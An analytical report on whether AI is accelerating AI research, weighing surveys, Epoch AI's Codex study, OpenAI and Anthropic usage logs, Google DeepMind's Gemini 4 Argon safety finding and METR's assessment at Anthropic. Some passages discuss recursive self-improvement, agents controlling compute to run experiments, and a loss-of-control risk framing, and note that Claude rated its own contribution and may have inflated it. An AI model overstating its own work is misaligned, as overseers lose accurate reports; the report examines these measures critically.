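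According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a labour speed-up of about twelvefold by the autumn, three times the March figure. The two figures may well measure different things, since the March poll covered only output on certain projects. The informal reports also had no fixed question or known group of respondents. Better tools probably explain some of the rise, but we can learn little from its size.

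### Epoch AI's study of Codex

Finished code offers another kind of evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the code would need to produce it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each contributor on each working day.

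In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained code that would have taken at least 24 hours to write by hand. A year earlier the share was 2.0%, though that figure comes from only 101 working days. The share of days with at least 12 hours' worth of code fell from 14.9% to about 7% in the second half of 2025, then rose in 2026, first to 18% and then to 25.1%.

Epoch AI does not turn these shares into a single uplift. For someone who works eight hours, a day with 24 hours' worth of code would imply an uplift of at least 3, and a day with 12 hours' worth would imply at least 1.5. By that measure, three in four days in the latest quarter fell short of 1.5. AI may still have been useful on those days, because the estimate leaves out meetings and reviewing other people's code, which may take up much of an engineer's day.

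Epoch AI calls its estimate an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently, rather than spending 24 hours reproducing the same code. Long or complicated changes also aren't necessarily valuable.

The AI judges' estimates are also uncertain. The judges agreed closely on which changes were larger, but for a typical change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. METR had found that its own AI judge's estimates were within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but that check doesn't apply to Epoch AI's judges, which saw only the code changes and their descriptions, not full records of the work. Comparisons between quarters are more reliable than the hour estimates, because judges that always guess too high should inflate every quarter. These comparisons would still mislead if AI had made the code wordier over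 time and the judges mistook the extra length for extra work.

Epoch AI also had no period without AI to compare against, because Codex was a coding agent from the start. The study covers product engineers building a coding agent, work that has something in common with AI research but involves much less waiting for experiments and choosing between ideas.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | What it measures | Compared with | Likely bias | More than one AI laboratory? |
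|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 trial | Time per task | Tasks on which chance ruled out AI | No clear direction, but old tools and a narrow setting | No, open-source developers |
| METR, follow-up trial | Time per task | Tasks on which chance ruled out AI | Too low | No, open-source developers |
| METR, Claude Code records | Time saved on AI-assisted tasks | An AI judge's estimate of the time without AI | Too high | No, METR staff |
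| METR, 2026 survey | Perceived gains in speed and value | Work without AI, as respondents imagine it | Probably too high | No separate results for laboratories |
| Anthropic, March 2026 poll | Perceived gain in output | Work without AI, as respondents imagine it | Probably too high | No, Anthropic only |
| Redwood Research, Greenblatt's estimate | Labour speed-up | Anthropic without AI, as an outsider imagines it | Unknown | No, Anthropic only |
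| Epoch AI, Codex study | Hours of unaided work in each day's code | AI judges' estimates, and earlier quarters | Too high | No, OpenAI only |

Knowing the direction of the bias still leaves a wide range of possible uplifts. METR's follow-up trial suggests an uplift above roughly 1.04 to 1.22, and its study of Claude Code records suggests one below 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. Greenblatt's 1.55 and Anthropic's 4 both fit in between. The trials and the staff records also involve different people and tasks, so they don't set strict limits on what researchers at a leading laboratory gain. The evidence makes it hard to believe that AI gave such researchers no help in early 2026, but it doesn't show whether the labour speed-up was modest or large. The models in the previous section suggest that an index would probably miss the change in overall pace from a modest speed-up but might well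 detect the change from a large one.

Better surveys could narrow the range, though METR and Greenblatt disagree about whom to ask. METR wants AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or researchers who study productivity, because it expects them to be less biased than people judging their own work. Greenblatt would prefer to survey employees who understand exactly what each measure of uplift means, even if they don't represent the whole staff. He would also like an outside party to run the survey the same way at every company. METR also wants to repeat its own survey inside the major companies.

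Asking the same question at several laboratories would give the right ratio between their gains even if staff exaggerated, provided they all did so to the same degree. That is a lot to assume. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains in value of any group in its survey, and METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings on overestimation. Answers from two laboratories could also differ because their staff had read or heard different things about AI.

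## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers record about AI in their research

AI companies log how long each AI agent runs, how much text it produces and which lines of code it writes, so they can count these things even if their staff misjudge how much the agents help. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such counts in 2026. The counts leave little doubt that AI now does a large part of the daily work at both companies, but it is much harder to infer a rate of progress from them.

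### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" within a year. It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal by its own measurements, and described how its researchers now work.

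By mid-August, coding agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, their total running time had been below the human total. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the total adds together the hours of agents running at the same time, including subagents, which are launched by other agents. A person who keeps three agents busy all workday reaches three agent-workdays, whatever the agents achieve. An agent stuck in a loop for eight hours adds eight times as much to the total as a better one that finishes the same task in an hour.

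Researchers also differ widely in how much they use agents, which the average does not show. OpenAI ranked its researchers by how much they used agents and priced that use at the rates outside customers pay. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, up from modest amounts in January, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. If nine researchers each ran one agent-workday a day and the tenth ran 22, the average would be 3.1, far above what most of them ran.

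The amount of text generated rose even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, that the median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (small chunks of text) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, though productivity in those roles surely didn't rise 13-fold. Agents write a lot as they work through many steps, so token counts jump in any department that moves from chatbots to agents.

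OpenAI also counted experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, even though OpenAI had paused some training for safety reasons that summer. The number rose as use of Codex grew. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, and more chips would allow more experiments per person with or without agents. Researchers can also raise the count by running smaller experiments.

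The kind of work researchers hand over has also changed. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of task, using Epoch AI's classification. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

As technical help from AI grew, OpenAI researchers asked their colleagues for less of it. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and spent the time improving other systems. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. This decline may be the most convincing evidence in the September account, because nobody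 can inflate it by running more agents. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time this saved.

Agents' success rates also generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Over the latest six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who may have to step in at any moment can't give full attention to something else, so a successful four-hour task frees up less than four hours. The published rates also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, so they are too high if agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge.

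OpenAI thinks that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", and describes this as an impression that many of its staff share and that is consistent with the data. It does not present these figures as a measure of overall acceleration. It expects the pace of progress to lag behind them, because the work that agents do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and because computing power may constrain research more as other bottlenecks ease.

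### Two months later

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November in a second *Research acceleration* post (2026). In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, roughly four times the August figure, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents did an average of 5.7 workdays' worth of running time per researcher each day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 a day.

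The share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate.

A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on agents' overall success rate, because they are much better at some tasks than at others. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If a team delegates only these two kinds of task, and checks make up a tenth of them, agents will succeed 30% of the time. If checks make up four tenths, agents will succeed 47% of the time without having improved. A change in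 the mix can also hide real gains, because researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's success rates with forecasts based on benchmarks. Extrapolating from capability scores to METR's time horizons gives the best models at the start of September a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI, which puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which designers choose partly because a computer can score them. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, in which case an agent that fails at them isn't necessarily weak. Still, success on researchers' own tasks is more relevant than benchmark forecasts for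 judging AI's effect on research.

The November material also reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, so agents multiply each person's value by about 1.67. Since a labour speed-up is worth more than the same increase in headcount, the equivalent labour speed-up would be at most 1.67. In the simple model used earlier, with compute multipliers and training compute contributing equally, that gives an overall acceleration of no more than about 1.15. The answers are guesses, and some respondents may have compared frontier agents with older agents instead of with none, in which case the full benefit would be larger. Still, the estimate is far smaller than one would expect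 from the growth in tokens or running time.

OpenAI's interviews come closest to linking agents with better models, although researchers complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are recollections about a few ideas, and Anthropic found that contributions its staff first credited to Mythos Preview often turned out to be smaller or different when examined more closely. But if agents did supply important ideas for a new model, counts of code or hours would not have recorded that contribution.

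### Anthropic's code

Anthropic's best-known figures are about code. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, reaching the eightfold increase that Kwa analysed.

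The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put it at 90% or more, but the company explains that they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged for production that the company could trace to Claude. The tracing is incomplete, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically.

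According to the two published figures, an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024, and up to 20% of it doesn't come from Claude. That remainder could be as much as 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. People who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be writing more of it by hand than before, so much of the remainder is probably machine-made too, and the total machine-written share is probably above 80%.

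A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a proportionate gain in speed. Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, productivity would rise less than twofold, not the tenfold that the share might suggest, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very little value. Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the fixes seem to be work done only because AI made it easy, since no one would have spent four years on them.

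Anthropic also recorded how often Claude succeeded in its engineers' coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, asking Claude what it would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test shows Claude improving at choosing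 a next step, but a researcher who always followed its advice would abandon many good decisions as well as bad ones.

### How Claude came to lead 26% of the work

In August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A month later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which sets out ways to track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

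IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and arranged them in a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model used the findings to rate each kind of task on Epoch AI's automation scale, from AL0 to AL5.

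At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "led", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. At AL5, it works entirely on its own. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher. The Rundown AI adds that Anthropic weighted the tasks by human working time, so longer tasks count for more.

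Some of the steepness of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months comes from the scale. If "led" means doing most of a task, and Claude could do 45% of every task in February and 55% in August, the share of tasks it led would jump from zero to 100%, although it had taken over only another tenth of the work. Anthropic's tasks vary too much for a jump that extreme, but with more than 90% of the work already at collaboration or above, many tasks may have been close to the threshold for "led".

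Another problem is that Claude rated its own contribution. It might have been too generous, or relied on documents in which enthusiastic staff exaggerated what it did. If the bias was the same in both months, it would inflate the 26% but leave most of the growth real. But the bias may have differed, because staff who delegate more also leave more written records of what Claude did. The list of tasks is also from July, so it describes what people were doing once they had strong models, which may differ from what they did in February. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its data to monitor these measures, which would help more with the bias in Claude's ratings than with the choice of tasks.

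Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not show how much time Claude saves. If the weights reflect how long the tasks would take without AI, and people now spend no time on the work Claude leads, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.35 from that work alone. But people and Claude collaborated on roughly another two thirds of the work. The total speed-up depends mostly on how much time that collaboration saved, which the scale does not record.

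### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The main figures from the two companies look like this side by side:

| Developer | Measure | Figure | Period | Whose work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays | Mid-August 2026 | The whole research organisation |
| OpenAI | Agent running time per researcher per day | 5.7 workdays | October 2026 | The whole research organisation |
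| OpenAI | Median daily agent use at list prices | Over $600, then $2,400 | Mid-August, then October 2026 | The whole research organisation |
| OpenAI | Success without intervention, tasks of 4–8 hours | 35% | October 2026 | Tasks that researchers delegated |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code traced to Claude | Over 80% | May 2026 | The company's codebase |
| Anthropic | Merged code per engineer, relative to 2024 | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Engineers |
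| Anthropic | Success on the most open-ended tasks | 76% | May 2026 | Claude Code sessions |
| Anthropic | Share of work that Claude led | 26% | August 2026 | Model-development tasks |

Hours, dollars, lines of code and shares of tasks have no common unit. The success rates of 76% for Claude and 35% for OpenAI's agents aren't comparable either. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long a person would need, and an open-ended task can take an hour or a month. Each company also uses its own AI judge, with its own rules for what counts as success.

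The figures also differ in whom they cover. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, including those who manage projects or build infrastructure. If it moved its infrastructure engineers to another department, its figures per researcher would change even if everyone worked as before. Anthropic's code figure covers engineers, while its 26% figure covers only tasks. Alphabet's claim that AI generated half of Google's new code covers an even broader group, since much of Google's code is unrelated to AI research.

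The median researcher's agent use at OpenAI roughly quadrupled between August and October, so if two companies' figures were recorded two months apart, they could easily differ more because of timing than because of any real difference between the companies. Comparing each company with its own past is safer, provided that it keeps its definitions fixed. OpenAI's accounts do not fully meet this condition, because it reported agent time per workday of human labour in September and per researcher in November.

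The companies also differ in how much they publish. Naam argues that OpenAI has set the standard, that Google appears to be following, and that Anthropic has released less detailed data than either. His criticism is fair for success rates by task length. Anthropic has disclosed more about the share of its overall research that AI performs, which cannot be determined from agent logs alone, but it had METR withhold much of the evidence behind the outside assessment. None of these records can be assumed to apply to Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Mistral, or to the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. A developer with fewer chips per researcher could run just as many agents but gain much less from them.

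### From activity to progress

Activity records are good evidence of adoption. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and people who use thousands of dollars' worth of computing power a day on a tool expect to get something from it. But because OpenAI makes its own models, its researchers don't pay the prices used in these figures, and they may use agents for work that an outside customer would not pay for.

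The records are also good evidence of what people delegate and where work piles up next. At OpenAI, agents took over much of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do. Anthropic reports that reviewing code became a bottleneck once staff began to produce so much of it. The company responded by having Claude review every proposed change too. When it tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Anthropic also has far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. So speeding up one step has moved the delay to another, as Amdahl's law predicts, and some of the additional output is now waiting for someone to look at it.

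None of the counts shows whether models are improving faster than before. An experiment that an agent completes in an afternoon adds to the count even if it doesn't lead to a better model. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step of the research can hold up the rest. The November post also lists a capability index, the OpenAI ECI, which measures the models themselves, unlike the counts of experiments and lines of code.

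## Google DeepMind's report of no significant overall acceleration

Google DeepMind looked for acceleration in model capabilities, using its own index, the GCI, instead of counting code or experiments. It reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in a section on the risks of AI doing machine learning research. It also found that some parts of the research are becoming automated, but that humans remain involved.

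"End-to-end" means the whole process, from an idea to a better model, so the finding is about overall acceleration. "Significant" could mean either that any change was too small to matter or that it was too small to distinguish from normal variation in the data. In the second, statistical sense, a laboratory could truthfully report no significant acceleration even if its pace had risen by a quarter.

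### The trend in the GCI

Google computed the GCI from the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks. The index had risen by about 0.1 points a month for two years. Argon scored about 3.3, above the trend, and Google attributed the excess to more computing power and organisational investment.

The index uses 92 benchmarks, more than twice as many as Ho and colleagues used, so no single test can move it much. Having 123 models helps less than it might seem. Most of them help to estimate how hard each benchmark is, but the laboratory's pace depends on the few models that were its best when they came out. A developer releases only a handful of those a year, so a two-year trend may rest on about ten models.

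### What the test could detect

If a laboratory's pace rises by a factor a and stays there for m months, its index ends up above the old trend by

excess = 0.1 × m × (a − 1)

If Google's pace doubled, as METR estimated Anthropic's did, Google would be 0.6 points above its trend after six months. With a 10% speed-up, it would be 0.06 points above.

Whether anyone would notice an acceleration depends on how far models normally fall from the trend line. The table shows how long an analyst would wait if models typically land 0.2 points above or below the line, which is two months of normal progress, and the analyst requires an excess of twice that, 0.4 points, before calling it an acceleration. The labour speed-ups come from the simple model used earlier, with training compute and compute multipliers contributing equally.

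| Labour speed-up | Overall acceleration | Excess after 6 months | Excess after 12 months | Months until the excess reaches 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 40 |
| 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 4 |

A labour speed-up of 1.44 times would take more than three years to detect, and even one of 2.25 times, which would transform most people's jobs, would take 16 months. Six months at 1.15 times the old pace, the highest implied by OpenAI staff's answers about headcount, would add about 0.09 extra points, or less than one month of normal progress.

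The scatter of 0.2 is an assumption. If models stay within 0.05 points of the line, an excess of 0.1 would be enough to detect acceleration, and the analyst would catch a 10% speed-up after ten months. A larger scatter would lengthen every detection time in the table.

The calculations also assume that the pace changed all at once, but AI tools improve gradually. If Google's pace had climbed steadily from normal to double over six months, the excess at the end would have been 0.3 points instead of 0.6, because the pace would have averaged only 1.5 times normal.

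The flat trend rules out, fairly firmly, a doubling in the rate of progress that had already lasted a year. Such a doubling would have added 1.2 points, as much as a year of normal progress, and ordinary scatter is unlikely to have hidden it. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method usually detected a true doubling within a few months. Google's finding is therefore good evidence that its models were not improving at twice the old rate for most of the past year, but weak evidence about speedups below about 1.5 times the old rate.

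### Delays and the choice of baseline

The delay between research and released models weakens the test further. Google was already giving selected users access to Argon by 30 September, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) appeared, and it had to train and test the model before that. Suppose training and testing took three months, and Google's research had doubled in speed at the start of April. Argon would then include three months of the faster research, from April to June, and would be 0.3 points above the trend. The research from July to September would affect only later models.

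Google's figures on how its staff use AI run from April to September, and AI's part in the work grew a great deal over those months. The model Google tested was mostly developed when AI was doing less. The flat trend and the rising use of AI therefore describe somewhat different periods and don't contradict each other.

Google's baseline also makes an acceleration harder to find. Its trend covers the two years to October 2026, so it begins after the speed-up that Ho and colleagues dated to April 2024. A steady rise over those two years means that Google has kept up the faster pace, and a comparison with 2023 might well show an acceleration. That would be weak evidence of AI doing research, though, because the 2024 speed-up had other likely causes.

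Including recent models in the trend line makes any recent acceleration look smaller. For example, if an index rises by 0.1 points a month for 18 months and then by 0.2 points a month for six, it rises by an average of 0.125 points a month over the two years. The last six months look 1.6 times as fast as that average, although the pace doubled. A fairer test would fit the line only to models from an early period. Choosing that period still requires judgement, because AI was already writing some code at the laboratories by then, and any help it gave is part of the baseline.

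The choice of models matters as much as the choice of dates. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own capability index, scored Argon at 53. Google's previous model above the Flash class, its line of smaller and faster models, was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came out more than seven months earlier and scored 30. A comparison of only the large models shows no change for seven months and then a 23-point jump, but nearly half of that gain came before Argon, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 41.

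The long gap between large models may explain Argon's high GCI score. For seven months Google's newest models were small, which probably understated what the laboratory could build. Its next large model then incorporated several months of accumulated research at once. A trend drawn partly through Flash models would be too low, so a large model would score above it even if the pace of research had not changed.

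### Explaining Argon's excess

Google attributes the high point at the end of an otherwise flat trend to more computing power and organisational investment. An acceleration would look the same at first, so the finding of no significant overall acceleration depends on Google's explanation being right.

Extra training compute could plausibly raise a model's score as much as faster research would. If training compute normally supplies half of the trend, it adds 0.05 points a month. If Google gave Argon the compute it would otherwise have used six months later, Argon would score 0.3 points above the trend. A laboratory whose researchers had worked four times as fast for six months would get the same 0.3 points, so the index could not show which had happened.

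Google knows how much computing power it used to train Argon and its earlier models, so it could work out what score the earlier relationship between compute and capability would predict for Argon. If Argon beat that prediction too, greater computing power would not fully explain its score.

"More compute" could mean more chips for training or for experiments. It could also mean letting the finished model use more compute on each answer, which raises its score without any new research. Argon seems to use a lot. On the Artificial Analysis index, it averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score with 27,000. This comparison doesn't show that Argon uses more than earlier Gemini models did, but it does show how much token use can vary between models with the same score.

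The term "organisational investment" is even vaguer. It covers hiring people or merging teams, which would speed up research without any help from AI. But it also covers reorganising teams around AI agents, in which case AI would cause some of the speedup. Anyone who lists organisational investment as an alternative explanation to AI therefore needs to specify which kind they mean.

Even if Google is right about the causes, the excess remains, because overall acceleration includes the effect of extra chips. So Google's argument about Argon is only an argument that AI did not cause the excess, which differs from the claim in the heading of its finding.

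Later models could help show whether Argon reflects a one-time increase in computing power or a lasting acceleration. A one-time increase would lift Argon and its successors above the old trend by the same amount. A lasting acceleration would keep widening the gap. At 1.5 times the old pace, the gap would be 0.3 points after six months and 0.6 after a year. Faster growth in computing power would also widen the gap, so researchers would still need the chip records.

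The rest of the Gemini 4 family came out too soon after Argon to be of much use in judging acceleration. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), by Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu, introduced Carbon as the company's strongest model on 28 October, about two weeks after Argon's launch. Normal progress over two weeks is 0.05 points. Models released so close together also probably share much of their research, so four high scores from one family are closer to one observation than to four.

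### Which parts of the research AI does

Several kinds of evidence support Google's other finding, about partial automation. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), citing the Argon document, reports that AI produces over 75% of the laboratory's production code. AI did most of the work in about 44% of code changes in April and 91% in September. Yet in around 88% of code changes, people still had to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute themselves.

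Google also counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before being added to the shared code. Autonomous agents made 7.5% of them in April and 11.9% in September. The September figure leaves 88.1% that agents did not make alone, so it and the 88% probably come from the same measurement and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence that people are still needed.

Google's staff have largely handed over the writing of changes to AI, but they still direct the work. In five months, the share of changes written mainly by AI rose from under half to nearly all, while the share made by agents alone grew by only 4.4 percentage points.

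Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the growth in autonomous work sped people up. If every pull request takes equal effort and those from autonomous agents take people no time, people had to handle 92.5% of the work in April and 88.1% in September, which makes them 1.05 times as fast. If this held for all of their research, not just the code, overall progress would be about 1.2% faster, and the GCI would gain less than 0.01 points in six months. Any larger gain must have come from the changes that people and AI made together. The published shares don't show how much time people saved on those, because a change that needed one correction and a change that needed an afternoon of corrections both count towards the 88%.

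Besides shares of code, the report's evidence includes a 74-task benchmark called Google RE-Bench, 1,389 agent runs, and a survey of twelve research leaders. If the agent runs were a random sample, a success rate calculated from all of them would be accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 11 for a rate calculated from a single attempt at each of the 74 tasks.

Neither can show how fast Google's models are improving, because a success rate on given tasks doesn't account for the choice of what is worth trying.

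Research leaders are well placed to judge what delays a whole project, but there were only twelve of them. Even if Google had picked them at random from a large group and all twelve had given the same answer, more than a fifth of that group might still disagree. They also work for one company and have read much the same internal reports. Their answers are more useful for explaining where research gets stuck than for estimating its speed.

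### Kavukcuoglu's account in November

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Kavukcuoglu that seemed to conflict with the report. According to The News International, he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. He also linked it to a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models coming out between 13 October and 18 November.

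Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that the interview never directly quotes Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement". The phrase is the newspaper's summary, and the interview gives no figure for how much the technique helped. Kavukcuoglu had been more specific ten days earlier on Google DeepMind's podcast. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports him as saying that AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. He added that a complete cycle, in which AI develops one generation after another without people, is still far off. Google didn't disclose the size of the agents' share.

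Both accounts can be true. The simplest reason is that AI can contribute a lot to progress without changing its pace, because ideas get harder to find, as Cotra argues. If Google's progress would have slowed from 0.1 points a month to 0.08 without AI, and AI made up the difference, the index would keep rising in a straight line and Google would rightly report no acceleration. AI would still be responsible for a fifth of current progress, and the head of the laboratory could fairly call it a major factor. Any capability index would look the same if AI contributed nothing and ideas were as easy to find as ever.

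A laboratory can also release models faster without making faster progress. According to Faisal, the four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. If AI helps a laboratory turn one body of research into four products in five weeks, customers will see more releases, but the best model may be no better than it would have been without that help.

Google's best-documented example of AI improving its own successors is small. Faisal recalls that in 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, made one key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. That part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. For a laboratory whose effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, a 1% saving equals less than two days of progress. Only a great many such discoveries would change the slope of the GCI, although each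 would be a real case of AI helping to build AI.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon. In October Google attributed the model's high score to computing power and organisation. In November its chief, Kavukcuoglu, was reported as saying that a run of models including Argon owed much to self-improvement. If AI was a major reason for Argon's quality, the October explanation should have mentioned it. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking mainly of the later models or the speed of the releases, but Carbon followed Argon so closely that AI can hardly have become important between the two.

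Both accounts come from the company, but its incentives differ between them. Google reported its finding in a chapter on loss of control, where an acceleration would have been a sign of danger. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory in August, and Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. Worries about that spending had recently cut Alphabet's market value by about half a trillion dollars in one day, Faisal writes, and Kavukcuoglu has to show that the money is paying off. That gives him a reason to emphasize how much AI is doing for Gemini.

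The October finding is better evidence about the pace of progress than the November remark, because it rests on a measurement and the remark includes no number. But the remark makes Google's explanation of Argon's excess less certain. If agents are choosing and running some of the experiments, then some of the new chips are doing work that the agents assigned, so extra computing power and AI's help are no longer separate causes.

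## METR's outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to measure its pace of progress, whereas Google measured its own. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, which amounts to roughly half a year of work for one person. METR interviewed some fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. A longer list from METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

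Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive the unreleased models to test for itself, so its estimate depends on Anthropic having scored them properly.

METR had more freedom here than in some of its other work on Anthropic. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For the acceleration assessment, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled which non-public evidence METR could publish.

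### An index rising 1.9 times as fast

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, joined to Epoch AI's public data. The two datasets are only weakly linked, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits a trend line that can change slope once, as Ho and colleagues did, and divides the second slope by the first.

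METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before that, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa explains that the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. It also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty varies, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This assumption matters because the scores alone don't determine how far apart the hardest tasks are on the scale. A recent model that solves a few more of these tasks gains many points if they are far apart, which makes progress seem to speed up, but far fewer if they are close together.

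METR's broader judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The judgement rests partly on evidence the public can't see, and Brinsa notes that most but not all of METR's team agreed with it. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, and a model could get better at them twice as fast without improving nearly as quickly at deciding which experiment to run next.

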